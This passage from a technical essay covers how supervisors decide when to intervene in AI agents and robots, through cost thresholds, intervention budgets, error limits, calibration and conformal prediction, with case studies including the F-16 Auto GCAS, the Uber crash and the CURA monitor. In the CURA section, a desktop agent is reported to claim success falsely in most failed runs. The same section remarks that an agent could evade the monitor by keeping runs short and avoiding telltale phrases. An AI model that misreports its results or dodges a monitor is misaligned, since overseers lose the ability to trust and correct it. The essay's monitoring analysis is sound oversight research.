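
The implied ratio is also the slope of the frontier at the operating point. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's original result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. An operator who has measured this curve can therefore estimate the slope from two nearby points without knowing any probabilities.

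Moderate errors in the cost ratio, *c*/*V*, reduce the net benefit only slightly, because it changes slowly near its maximum. The net benefit counts each success as 1 and subtracts *c*/*V* for each intervention. If the true ratio is 0.05, the best threshold of 0.85 gives a net benefit of 961.9 per 1,000 tasks, and a threshold of 1 gives 961.5. An operator who wrongly assumed a ratio of 0.01 would lose the equivalent of about 3 successes per 1,000 tasks, and one who assumed 0.2 would lose about 8.

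A compromise threshold therefore loses little even when people disagree widely about *c*/*V*. Suppose one group puts *c*/*V* at 0.01 and another at 0.2. If the first group's threshold of 0.40 is used and the second group is right, the loss is equivalent to 37 successes per 1,000 tasks, and the operator would have done better with no supervisor. If the second group's threshold of 1.52 is used and the first group is right, the loss is 16. A threshold of 1.1 keeps the loss to 6 or less whichever group is right.

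### Setting a budget for interventions

A cap on interventions makes it unnecessary to assign them a cost. *MOBA* (2019) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors subject to a limit on how often a classifier abstains. The model requires only the costs of the different errors. If all failures are equally serious, even those costs are unnecessary, and the supervisor intervenes in the tasks with the highest alarm scores until it reaches the cap.

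In the worked example, a budget of 100 interventions per 1,000 tasks sets the threshold at 1.72. The supervisor then catches 61 failing tasks, and 954 tasks succeed. A task at that threshold has a 32% chance of failing, so one more success would take only about 3.7 more interventions. A manager can use the 3.7 figure to decide whether to hire another operator.

A budget can also fall between the intervention rates that two neighboring thresholds produce. Suppose a supervisor rates tasks from 1 to 5, with 6% of tasks rated 5 and another 9% rated 4. If the budget is 10%, intervening only in tasks rated 5 leaves part of it unused, and intervening in all tasks rated 4 or 5 exceeds it. Franc and colleagues choose at random among the tied cases. Here, the supervisor would intervene in every task rated 5 and in a random four-ninths of those rated 4.

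A budget suits an operator whose fallback has a fixed capacity, but it stays the same however many tasks are failing. If the acting system in the example deteriorated until 200 of every 1,000 tasks would fail, a supervisor held to 100 interventions would miss 112 failures instead of 39, with no change in its intervention rate. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), warns that fewer interventions may reduce cost but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety or task completion.

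### How ThriftyDAgger turns a budget into thresholds

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed an influential method for budgeting help to robots. A robot learns a task by imitating a person, who sometimes takes over to show it what to do. Software decides when to hand over control, so the software is the supervisor and the person is the fallback (the paper calls the person the supervisor). The user specifies a target α, the share of time steps at which the robot should request an intervention, and the method does the rest:

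1. It trains several versions of the robot's control policy on different random samples of the person's demonstrations. The more their proposed actions differ in a given state, the higher that state's novelty score.
2. It trains another model to estimate how likely the robot is to reach its goal from each state, giving less weight to success that lies further in the future. The risk score is 1 minus this estimate.
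3. It scores all the states the robot has already visited and sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile. With α at 1% and 10,000 visited states, 100 states lie above the novelty threshold and 100 above the risk threshold.
4. It hands control to the person when either score exceeds its threshold.

The two scores detect different problems. A robot in an unfamiliar position has no demonstration to imitate. A robot fitting a ring over a peg may be in a familiar position but still be likely to fail, because the movement has to be precise.

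The target is only approximate. Because either score can trigger a handover, the total can be as much as twice α. In a simulated task with a target of 1%, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but they total 1.94% if the two sets of steps do not overlap. The quantile is also calculated over states, not handovers. A robot that is stuck for twenty steps adds twenty risky states to the data but would need only one intervention. An operator with a strict limit should therefore count the actual handovers in a trial and adjust the thresholds.

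In the simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues gave each method 30 demonstrations and then 10,000 steps of practice with interventions. One of the methods was SafeDAgger, an older method that hands over control when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the person's. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with a method in which the person watched constantly and decided when to take over, and 24 with SafeDAgger. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 17 with SafeDAgger. It requested help 1.35 times per successful attempt with ThriftyDAgger and 4 times with SafeDAgger.

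They also tested the method on a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help, averaging 0.4 interventions per attempt. The method in which a person chose when to intervene matched both the success rate with help and the number of interventions, but someone had to watch throughout.

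In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game only when no robot needed them. When the method left people to choose when to intervene, they watched the robots continuously and did not play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Tasks completed by the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
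| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| Person decides when to intervene | 10.6 | 198.0 | not applicable | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger's 7.9 interventions came to about one per 100 robot actions, consistent with its 1% target. Participants completed more robot tasks and found more cards with ThriftyDAgger than with any other method.

Each method trained its own robot, and a robot that has learned more needs less help under any threshold, so these results do not isolate the effect of the budget. Hoque and colleagues tested only one target, which gives one operating point per method. They left the effect of changing the target to future work, but suggest that it could vary with the time of day, for example with fewer requests at night when fewer operators are available.

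### Using two thresholds to avoid repeated handovers

A supervisor that checks a task continually also has to decide when to return control. With only one threshold, a score that hovers near it can cause a handover every few steps. If the threshold is 0.5 and successive scores are 0.52, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.47, the supervisor hands control to the person twice and takes it back twice in four steps.

*LazyDAgger* (2021) solves this problem with two thresholds. The person takes over when the score rises above the higher threshold and returns control only when the score falls below the lower one. If the lower threshold in the example were 0.3, the person would take over once and stay in control for all four steps. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

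Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* the time lost in switching control to the person and back, and *I* the average length of an intervention. Suppose one threshold leads to five interventions of 4 steps each, while two thresholds lead to one intervention of 30 steps. If switching takes 10 steps, the burden is 70 with one threshold and 40 with two. If it takes 1 step, the burden is 25 with one threshold and 31 with two. Two thresholds therefore help most when a person has to stop other work and work out what the robot is doing.

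In three simulated control tasks, *LazyDAgger* made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. On a real robot that manipulated fabric, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with 21 switches, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10 with 53. However, the person performed more actions with LazyDAgger because each intervention lasted longer. LazyDAgger also randomly varied the person's actions during training to give the robot more diverse examples, so the extra successes cannot all be credited to the second threshold.

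ThriftyDAgger uses the same idea. It returns control only when the risk score is below the median for visited states and the robot's proposed action is close to what the person is doing. During training on the ring task, it needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful attempt, compared with 3.89 and 19.8 for SafeDAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger put less burden on the person only if each switch took more than about eight steps.

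A second threshold gives the operator another setting to choose, and results can depend heavily on both. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (*TubeDAgger*, 2025) varied the two thresholds in simulated movement tasks and found that LazyDAgger's performance was more sensitive to them than their own method's. Their method also needed fewer switches. It calculates in advance the range of states that an expert is likely to pass through at each moment, and sets both thresholds as fractions of the distance from the centre of that range to its edge. But it has to know how far through the task the robot is, and a badly estimated range makes training less effective.

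### Limiting one kind of error

Some operators can't put a price on a failure but know how many they can accept. Others know that users will switch off a supervisor that interrupts them too often. Both groups can set the threshold where the error rate they need to control reaches its limit.

In the worked example, if the supervisor may miss no more than 5% of failing tasks, the threshold is 0.36 and the supervisor raises 325 false alarms per 1,000 tasks. If it may instead interrupt no more than 5% of succeeding tasks, the threshold is 1.64. False alarms fall to 45, but the supervisor misses 36 of the 100 failing tasks.

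Anyone who sets a limit on one type of error should first check its effect on the other, which can be easy to overlook because the limit doesn't cover it. Reducing the permitted miss rate from 5% to 1%, for example, catches four more failing tasks but causes 240 more false alarms. Reliability falls from 979 to 978 successes per 1,000 tasks, because the fallback spoils more of those 240 good tasks than it saves of the four failing ones.

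The denominator matters as well. With the threshold at 1, the supervisor misses 16% of failing tasks, but only 2% of the tasks it leaves alone fail. Suppose the acting system improves until only 10 tasks in 1,000 would fail. The supervisor still misses 16% of those, so a limit on the miss rate requires the same threshold as before. A 2% limit on failures among the tasks left alone no longer requires a supervisor at all, since only 1% of tasks fail without one. The second kind of limit suits an operator who has promised a certain quality of finished work, and the first suits one who must catch a particular danger however rare it becomes. (Whether either limit will hold on new tasks depends on calibration.)

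An operator can also limit both kinds of intervention. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a classifier that uses two limits on its rejection rates instead of costs. Two limits can conflict. In the worked example, no threshold keeps both misses and false alarms below 5%, so an operator who needs to meet both limits has to find a better supervisor.

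### The F-16's limit on unwanted recoveries

The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS put avoiding harm and avoiding interference with the pilot's mission ahead of preventing collisions. Skoog's *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009), a presentation by the NASA manager of the test project, defines doing no harm as manoeuvring only when reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse. In effect, the rule against harm limits the harm rate, and the rule against interference limits false alarms.

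To set the limit on false alarms, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery unnecessary. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* how test pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers placed the trigger within the "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would first accept a recovery and the last moment when one would still clear the ground.

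Earlier systems set the limit as a height above the ground, but a height that is safe in level flight may be too low in a steep dive. According to Skoog's presentation, measuring the limit as available reaction time accounts for the dive angle, the speed and the aircraft's performance. The test flights began with at least four seconds and reduced this in stages to no less than 1.5 seconds, stopping the reductions sooner if the crew reached their comfort limit.

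Waiting also makes it easier to tell which pilots need help. Several seconds before impact, a pilot diving at the ground may be unconscious or carrying out a planned attack. A conscious pilot will normally have pulled up by the last second, so most of the aircraft still diving at that point need help. The recovery manoeuvre is fast and predictable, so delaying it barely lowers the rescue rate until shortly before the deadline. According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had occurred before, even while tightly restricting false alarms.

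Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots can turn it off, so their trust affects how many crashes it prevents. The interviews don't show how many false alarms ordinary pilots would tolerate, because the test pilots knew the system unusually well and had seen it work. The 98% figure is a design goal, and the number of pilots saved leaves out those the system failed to save.

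The system's success depends on more than the choice of threshold. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that changes since 2010 have extended protection and reduced the potential for unwanted recoveries. Engineers adjusted the predicted flight paths, recovery manoeuvres, altitude margins and pilot's controls. Moving the threshold alone would have improved one of these results and worsened the other.

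Regulators would face a similar choice with small civil aircraft. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a plan sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) call for limits on both unsafe behaviour and unwanted recoveries. They report few unwanted recoveries in 61.3 hours of test flights, which is little evidence for a limit on rare events. Even if there had been none, that many hours would only rule out a rate above about one per 20 hours with 95% confidence.

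### Uber's one-second delay

Uber's test car also waited before intervening to limit false alarms, but the wait used up time that the fallback needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the March 2018 crash, describes a feature called "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

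If the danger remained after one second, the car braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within preset limits on braking. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The NTSB's timeline differs slightly from the one Abraham and colleagues give. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 miles per hour. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it did not recognise that she was crossing the road. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay began. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the car struck her at 39 miles per hour.

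Removing the delay would probably not have prevented this collision. When the emergency began, the car needed about 27 metres to stop with the maximum braking Uber allowed, and it had about 22 metres left. A separate limit on how quickly the braking force could increase would have lengthened that distance. Braking immediately would have reduced the speed at impact, but the car had already lost more than four seconds because the software did not recognise the danger. A lower threshold for emergency braking would have helped only if the alarm score had risen sooner.

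The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. It found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing. The NTSB said an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber relied on the driver to act when the car held back, so its choice of delay depended on a rescue rate that a distracted driver could not provide.

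The F-16's Auto GCAS waits only while enough time remains for a recovery. Uber's system delayed for one second however little time was left, and at 44 miles per hour the car travelled about 20 metres in that second. Because the two delays work so differently, neither the crash nor the F-16 settles whether limiting false alarms is safe.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages while testing the effect, and then removed it. It also allowed braking force to increase more quickly, had the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object was reclassified. In Uber's simulation of the crash with a later version of the software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but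 by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. It had previously tested at up to 45 miles per hour, so the result does not show how many false alarms there would have been at the speed of the crash.

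## Calibrating the supervisor, and what calibration cannot change

Engineers use "calibration" for two jobs. Calibrating a score means converting it into a probability that matches observed failure frequencies. Calibrating a threshold means using test data to choose one that keeps an error rate below a promised level. The cost rule needs a calibrated score because it compares a failure probability with the relative cost of an intervention. An operator who only wants to avoid interrupting more than 5% of the tasks that would have succeeded can calibrate just the threshold.

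### Why recalibrating a score leaves the frontier unchanged

Suppose an engineer converts every alarm score *s* into a probability *T*(*s*), and *T* is strictly increasing, so a higher score always gives a higher probability. Then for any threshold *t*,

*T*(*s*) > *T*(*t*) exactly when *s* > *t*

The tasks above *T*(*t*) on the new scale are therefore the same tasks as those above *t* on the old one. Interrupting the same tasks gives the same intervention rate and reliability. This holds for every threshold, so the frontier does not move.

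Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this argument for AI agents and note its limits. The argument concerns which operating points are available, not which one a supervisor uses, so an engineer who rescales the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.5 moves the supervisor to a different point on the same frontier. In a simulated household, they applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, to an agent's confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but after they chose the thresholds again, the average shortfall from the best available action was still 0.318.

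Recalibration helps an operator set the right threshold. In the worked example with *c*/*V* at 0.05, the supervisor should intervene when the failure probability exceeds 7.6%. If the supervisor is overconfident in the acting system and puts the odds of failure at a quarter of their true value, it intervenes only once the true probability reaches 25%. This raises the threshold from 0.85 to 1.54, and successes fall from 975 to 960 per 1,000 tasks. Even after allowing for the interventions avoided, the operator loses the equivalent of 8 successes. Recalibrating the score recovers all of that loss without improving the ranking.

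A calibrated score also lets the operator predict an operating point before the outcomes are known. The sum of the failure probabilities of the tasks above the threshold is the expected number of failing tasks caught, and the sum for the remaining tasks is the expected number missed. With the threshold at 1, the 227 tasks above it have an average failure probability of 37% and the 773 below it average 2.1%, which gives the example's 84 catches and 16 misses.

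Some calibration methods make the frontier worse because they are not strictly increasing. They group neighbouring scores and give every task in a group the same probability, so the supervisor can no longer rank the tasks within it. Suppose the example's supervisor reported just two probabilities, 37% for scores above 1 and 2.1% for the rest. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but an operator with a budget of 100 interventions would have to pick 100 of the 227 riskier tasks at random, which would catch 37 failing tasks instead of 61 and lower successes from 954 to 932. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of loss with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores. It increased the average shortfall of their failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

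Temperature scaling, a popular way to correct overconfident neural networks, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of cases when there are only two possible outcomes, such as success and failure, but can change it when there are more. Suppose a robot is 73% confident in a plan that has one rival and 77% confident in another that has ten equally unlikely rivals. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 lowers these figures to 62% and 37%, so the second plan now looks riskier.

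The effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer. They compared each classifier's curve with the best possible curve for its overall accuracy, where it would answer every case it gets right before any it gets wrong. For three image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently reduced the calibration error but left the gap between the curves largely unchanged.

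### Calibrating by context

Calibration can improve the frontier when it uses information that the original score left out. Suppose an AI agent updates support tickets and changes payment records, and 100 tasks of each type have a raw alarm score of 0.6. Of these, 5 ticket updates and 40 payment changes would fail. If an engineer calibrates all the tasks together, 0.6 becomes 22.5%, the average of the two failure rates, and a supervisor with a 20% cut-off interrupts all 200 tasks. If the engineer calibrates each type separately, 0.6 becomes 5% for ticket updates and 40% for payment changes, and the supervisor interrupts only the payment changes.

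With the worked example's rescue rate of 0.9 and harm rate of 0.02, interrupting all 200 tasks adds 37 successes, and interrupting only the 100 payment changes adds 35. If the supervisor could not tell the task types apart and interrupted 100 of the 200 at random, it would add 19.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because no single increasing function can turn 0.6 into both 5% and 40%. Separate calibration changes the order of tasks across types, so a ticket update with a raw score of 0.8 may rank below a payment change with a score of 0.5. The order within each type stays the same, and so does that type's frontier. The pooled frontier improves because the supervisor moves interventions from the type where few are necessary to the type where many are. Using the same 20% cut-off for both types is best only if the costs, the rescue rate and the harm rate are the same for both.

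Differences in what a score means would explain why Safety Sentry's balanced threshold varied between services. But calibrating each context separately requires enough data in each one. If 40 of 100 payment changes fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 30% to 50%, clearly above the 20% cut-off. If 4 of 10 fail, the interval is 12% to 74%, and the engineer cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below the cut-off. Dividing the work into many small types can therefore hide real differences in risk behind noise.

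Training a second model to predict failures from both the score and the context can show whether the score leaves out useful information. If the second model ranks new tasks better than the score alone does, the frontier can still improve. Rabanser and Papernot connect this test with multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. Using a result by Gollakota and colleagues, they argue that little ranking error remains when no second model can predict a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does.

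### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction calibrates a threshold using only the ranking of past scores, so the scores need not be probabilities or follow any particular distribution. Suppose an engineer collects 99 successful runs, records the highest alarm score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance that the run triggers a false alarm is 5%.

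This argument does not depend on the quality of the score. A supervisor that assigned each run a random number would have the same 5% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of failures.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses conformal prediction in this way. It calibrates a failure detector on whole successful runs, because steps within a run depend on one another. This limits the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies the method to a different kind of intervention, in which software replaces a robot's original instruction with wording predicted to work better. The calibrated threshold limits how often the software switches when switching would not help.

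In 2023, Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to promise a success rate instead of a false-alarm rate. Their system, KnowNo, is the language-model planner that asks which bowl to put in the microwave. With a target of 85%, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each.
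2. The researchers label the correct option in 400 calibration scenarios and note the probability that the model gave it.
3. They sort these 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the cut-off. The correct option reached it in just over 85% of the scenarios.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off and asks a person if more than one remains.

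By the same ranking argument, the correct option remains in at least 85% of new scenarios. If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out any plan, a task fails only when the correct option has been removed, so the robot succeeds at least 85% of the time.

That 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers could have collected. About one in a hundred sets of 400 scenarios would give a true rate of 81% or less. Ren and colleagues wanted the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence for the set they had, so they used a stricter cut-off. With 400 scenarios, that means calibrating for about 89% to guarantee 85%.

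Tasks with several steps need a further change, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues scored each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model assigned to a correct option at any step. If that lowest probability meets the cut-off, every correct option in the task does too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The arm that sorted toy food chose correct plans in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method keeps adding options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With that method, the robot had to ask for help in every trial to choose correct plans equally often, and it asked at 72% of steps instead of 58%.

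In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, the plans were correct in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans. The guarantee does not cover these failures because it assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, and tested it without the physical robot, calibration kept the plans correct 87% of the time by raising the help rate to 86%.

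### Newer methods for robot policies

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their options are movements that the robot's control policy proposes, plus "none of the above". A learned simulator predicts the result of each movement, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and judges which match the instruction. Conformal prediction then narrows the list of options. The robot acts if one movement remains, asks a question if several options remain, and asks a person to correct its movements by remote control if only "none of the above" remains.

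Yuan and colleagues tested a method that separates questions, which are quick to answer, from physical corrections, which take longer. When the task was to place a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of steps with this method, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to take over, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. They counted each question as one step of intervention, so the comparison would be less favourable to the method if answering took longer.

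The method reportedly reached its 85% target for keeping the correct options on the list, but each test used only 40 cases. If 34 of 40 cases succeed (85%), the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 70% to 94%. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcomes of whole tasks to calibrate the threshold at which a supervisor intervenes. A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The supervisor predicts how far the model's next movement will differ from an expert's, and an expert policy chooses that movement instead when the predicted difference exceeds the threshold. Each takeover changes the situations the robot meets later, so runs recorded with one threshold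 cannot show what would have happened with another. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the robot on the calibration tasks with each of ten thresholds.

Liu and colleagues chose between the thresholds with Learn-then-Test, a procedure that accepts a threshold only if its results would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were at the limit. If the limit is 10%, for example, a threshold at that limit would have a 0.9^50, or 0.52%, chance of producing no failures in 50 tasks. Testing ten thresholds gives ten chances to accept a bad one by luck, so they divided their 5% allowance for this error equally, leaving 0.5% for each threshold. A threshold with no failures in 50 tasks would therefore narrowly miss the cutoff, and would need 51 tasks without a failure to pass. From the thresholds that passed, they chose the one with the fewest requests for help.

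In simulation, success rates reached the target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task group. In the twelfth, the robot succeeded in 78.9% of 1,000 test runs against a target of 80%, a shortfall within the margin of error. The other success rates were also surprisingly close to their targets. If each of the 20 calibration examples per task supplied one run, the ten tasks would give 200 runs, and a threshold would need at least 175 successes (87.5%) to pass with a target of 80%. The same robot model reached only 83% in the two other task groups with that target. The evaluation tasks may therefore have been harder than the calibration tasks, whereas the guarantee assumes that they are alike.

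Liu and colleagues also calibrated two weaker alarm scores with the same procedure and the same targets.

| How the robot decides when to ask | Share of decisions with help | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Distance from stored examples | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Spread of the model's action probabilities | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Predicted difference from an expert | 49.0% | 72.0% |

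These are averages over four groups of tasks for one robot model. With the weaker scores, the robot needed help with about ten percentage points more of the decisions and still completed fewer tasks. The guarantee holds only for the robot as tested. When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to the robot's stored examples, they recalibrated the threshold with new runs.

### CURA

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used Learn-then-Test to limit false alarms for an AI agent that operates a desktop computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The agent completed 290 of 361 test tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it claimed success at the end, and it never used the command for reporting failure, so its own reports were little help in deciding when to intervene.

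CURA watches the agent from outside and combines six signals at each step. They include phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, steps that are unusually long compared with those in successful runs, and unexpected changes on the screen. CURA adjusts the signals so that they average zero in successful runs, adds them to get a step score *Sₜ*, and keeps a running sum:

*Wₜ* = max(0, *Wₜ*₋₁ + *Sₜ* − 0.5)

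The alarm sounds when the sum *W* reaches the threshold. Subtracting 0.5 at each step makes *W* drift back to zero when nothing unusual is happening, so the effect of a single odd step soon fades. With a limit of 10% on false alarms, the threshold was 16.97. A step with a score of 2.5 adds 2 to *W*, so nine such steps in a row would set off the alarm.

Kumar and colleagues calibrated the threshold on successful runs only. They started with a very high threshold and worked down in a fixed order, testing whether each one kept the false-alarm rate below the limit. They stopped at the first threshold that failed and kept the one before it. This procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, so every test can use the full 5% allowance for error. With 290 successful runs and a limit of 10%, a threshold passes if it causes at most 20 false alarms (6.9%).

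| Limit on false alarms | False alarms in 290 successful runs | Failures detected, out of 71 | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 (2.4%) | 20 (28.2%) | 42 steps |
| 10% | 19 (6.6%) | 30 (42.3%) | 31 steps |
| 20% | 46 (15.9%) | 43 (60.6%) | 19 steps |

The 42.3% has a wide 95% interval, about 31% to 55%, because there were only 71 failures. Kumar and colleagues also randomly split the successful runs 200 times into separate parts for fitting the signals, choosing the threshold and testing it. With a 10% limit, the false-alarm rate on the test part averaged 5.6%, and CURA detected 41% of failures. The rate exceeded the limit in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the guarantee allows.

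Failing runs tend to be long, so a much simpler supervisor could judge a run by its length alone. Over complete runs, the total number of tokens (the units of text a language model produces) had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.828 for CURA's combined score, and the difference was not statistically significant. CURA's advantage was larger while runs were still in progress. With a 10% limit on false alarms, CURA detected 30 failures, while a running sum based only on tokens and an alarm that sounded at step 40 each detected 24. With a 20% limit, CURA detected 43, the token sum 27, and a step limit 33. With a 5% limit, the least cautious setting, CURA detected 20 and the token sum 19, so the extra signals made almost no difference.

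To test whether the alarms were useful, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold for the 20% limit. When the alarm sounded, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the recent steps and could send the agent a correction or order a new plan. CURA called the stronger model in 38 of the reruns (54%) and recovered 23 of the 70 tasks. Using the stronger model as the planner in all the failed tasks also recovered 23.

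Not all of these recoveries are due to the intervention, because an agent that repeats a task sometimes succeeds by chance. The researchers estimate that chance could account for 13 of the 23 recoveries in each group, and they did not test interventions at random moments. False alarms also led to failures. When the researchers reran the 46 successful tasks that had set off the alarm, 8 failed. The net gain was 15 tasks, which raised the share completed from 80.3% to 84.5%.

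CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It detected 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, but none of the five in document and media-player tasks, where the agent typically stopped early and wrongly claimed success. An agent could deliberately evade detection by keeping its runs short and leaving out the telltale phrases. The false-alarm rate also tripled when the same threshold was used with a different planner.

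### What each guarantee covers

A guarantee on the error rate is useful only if the operator knows which error it limits, which cases it averages over and what it assumes. All the methods assume new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. The table lists the other conditions.

| Method | Error it limits | What the rate averages over | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Failed tasks | New scenarios, with 99% confidence in the calibration set | The person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the plan |
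| Yuan and colleagues | Leaving a correct option off the list | New tasks and possible calibration sets | The descriptions of predicted results are accurate |
| Liu and colleagues | Failed tasks | New tasks, with 95% confidence in the calibration set | The robot and the expert stay the same |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Any false alarm during a run | Successful runs and possible calibration sets | The robot's policy stays the same |
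| *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* | Switching instructions when this does not help | Starting situations in which switching does not help | The robot's policy stays the same |
| Kumar and colleagues | Any false alarm during a run | Successful runs, with 95% confidence in the calibration set | The agent stays the same |

An operator who limits false alarms still has to check for missed interventions, because a supervisor that never intervenes has no false alarms.

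A promised rate can also hold on average but not for every group of tasks. If 900 easy tasks succeed 95% of the time and 100 hard ones succeed 45% of the time, the overall rate is 90%. With CURA's 10% limit on false alarms, the measured rate was 6.6% overall, but zero in image-editing tasks and 10.8% in tasks with several applications. A user who mostly works across several applications could therefore see a false-alarm rate above the limit. Promising a rate for each group requires calibrating each one separately, with enough runs in every group.

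The fewer runs an operator has for calibration, the more failures the supervisor must miss to guarantee a given false-alarm rate. In the worked example, limiting false alarms to 5% of succeeding tasks meant missing 36 of the 100 failing ones, but that threshold came from knowing the score distributions exactly. If the operator has only 290 successful runs and wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the threshold can cause no more than 8 false alarms in those runs, or 2.8%. That raises the threshold from 1.64 to about 1.9, and the supervisor misses about 46 failing tasks. With 2,900 successful runs, the limit is 125 false alarms, or 4.3%, and the supervisor misses about 39 failing tasks.

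## Checking that an intervention improves the outcome

A supervisor can predict the probability of failure exactly and still intervene in the wrong tasks. Suppose an AI agent has an 80% chance of failing at each of two tasks. In the first, it is searching the wrong folders but has plenty of time left, and a stronger model could save 90% of the runs that would fail. In the second, it has almost reached its time limit, and the stronger model could save only 5%. A supervisor that uses only the probability of failure must treat both tasks the same way.

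Intervention value is how much better the expected outcome is if the supervisor intervenes than if the acting system continues. In the notation of the cost rule, and measured in successes, it is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *c*/*V*

where *r* and *h* are now the rescue and harm rates for tasks in that particular state. With *h* at 0.02 and *c*/*V* at 0.05, intervening in the first task is worth 0.67 of a success, while intervening in the second loses 0.01.

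Failure risk is just *p*. If *r* and *h* are the same for every task, as the worked example assumed, intervention value rises with *p*, and a threshold on failure risk selects the right tasks. But if the riskiest tasks are also the hardest to rescue, the same threshold can select tasks where interventions achieve least.

### Learning to defer

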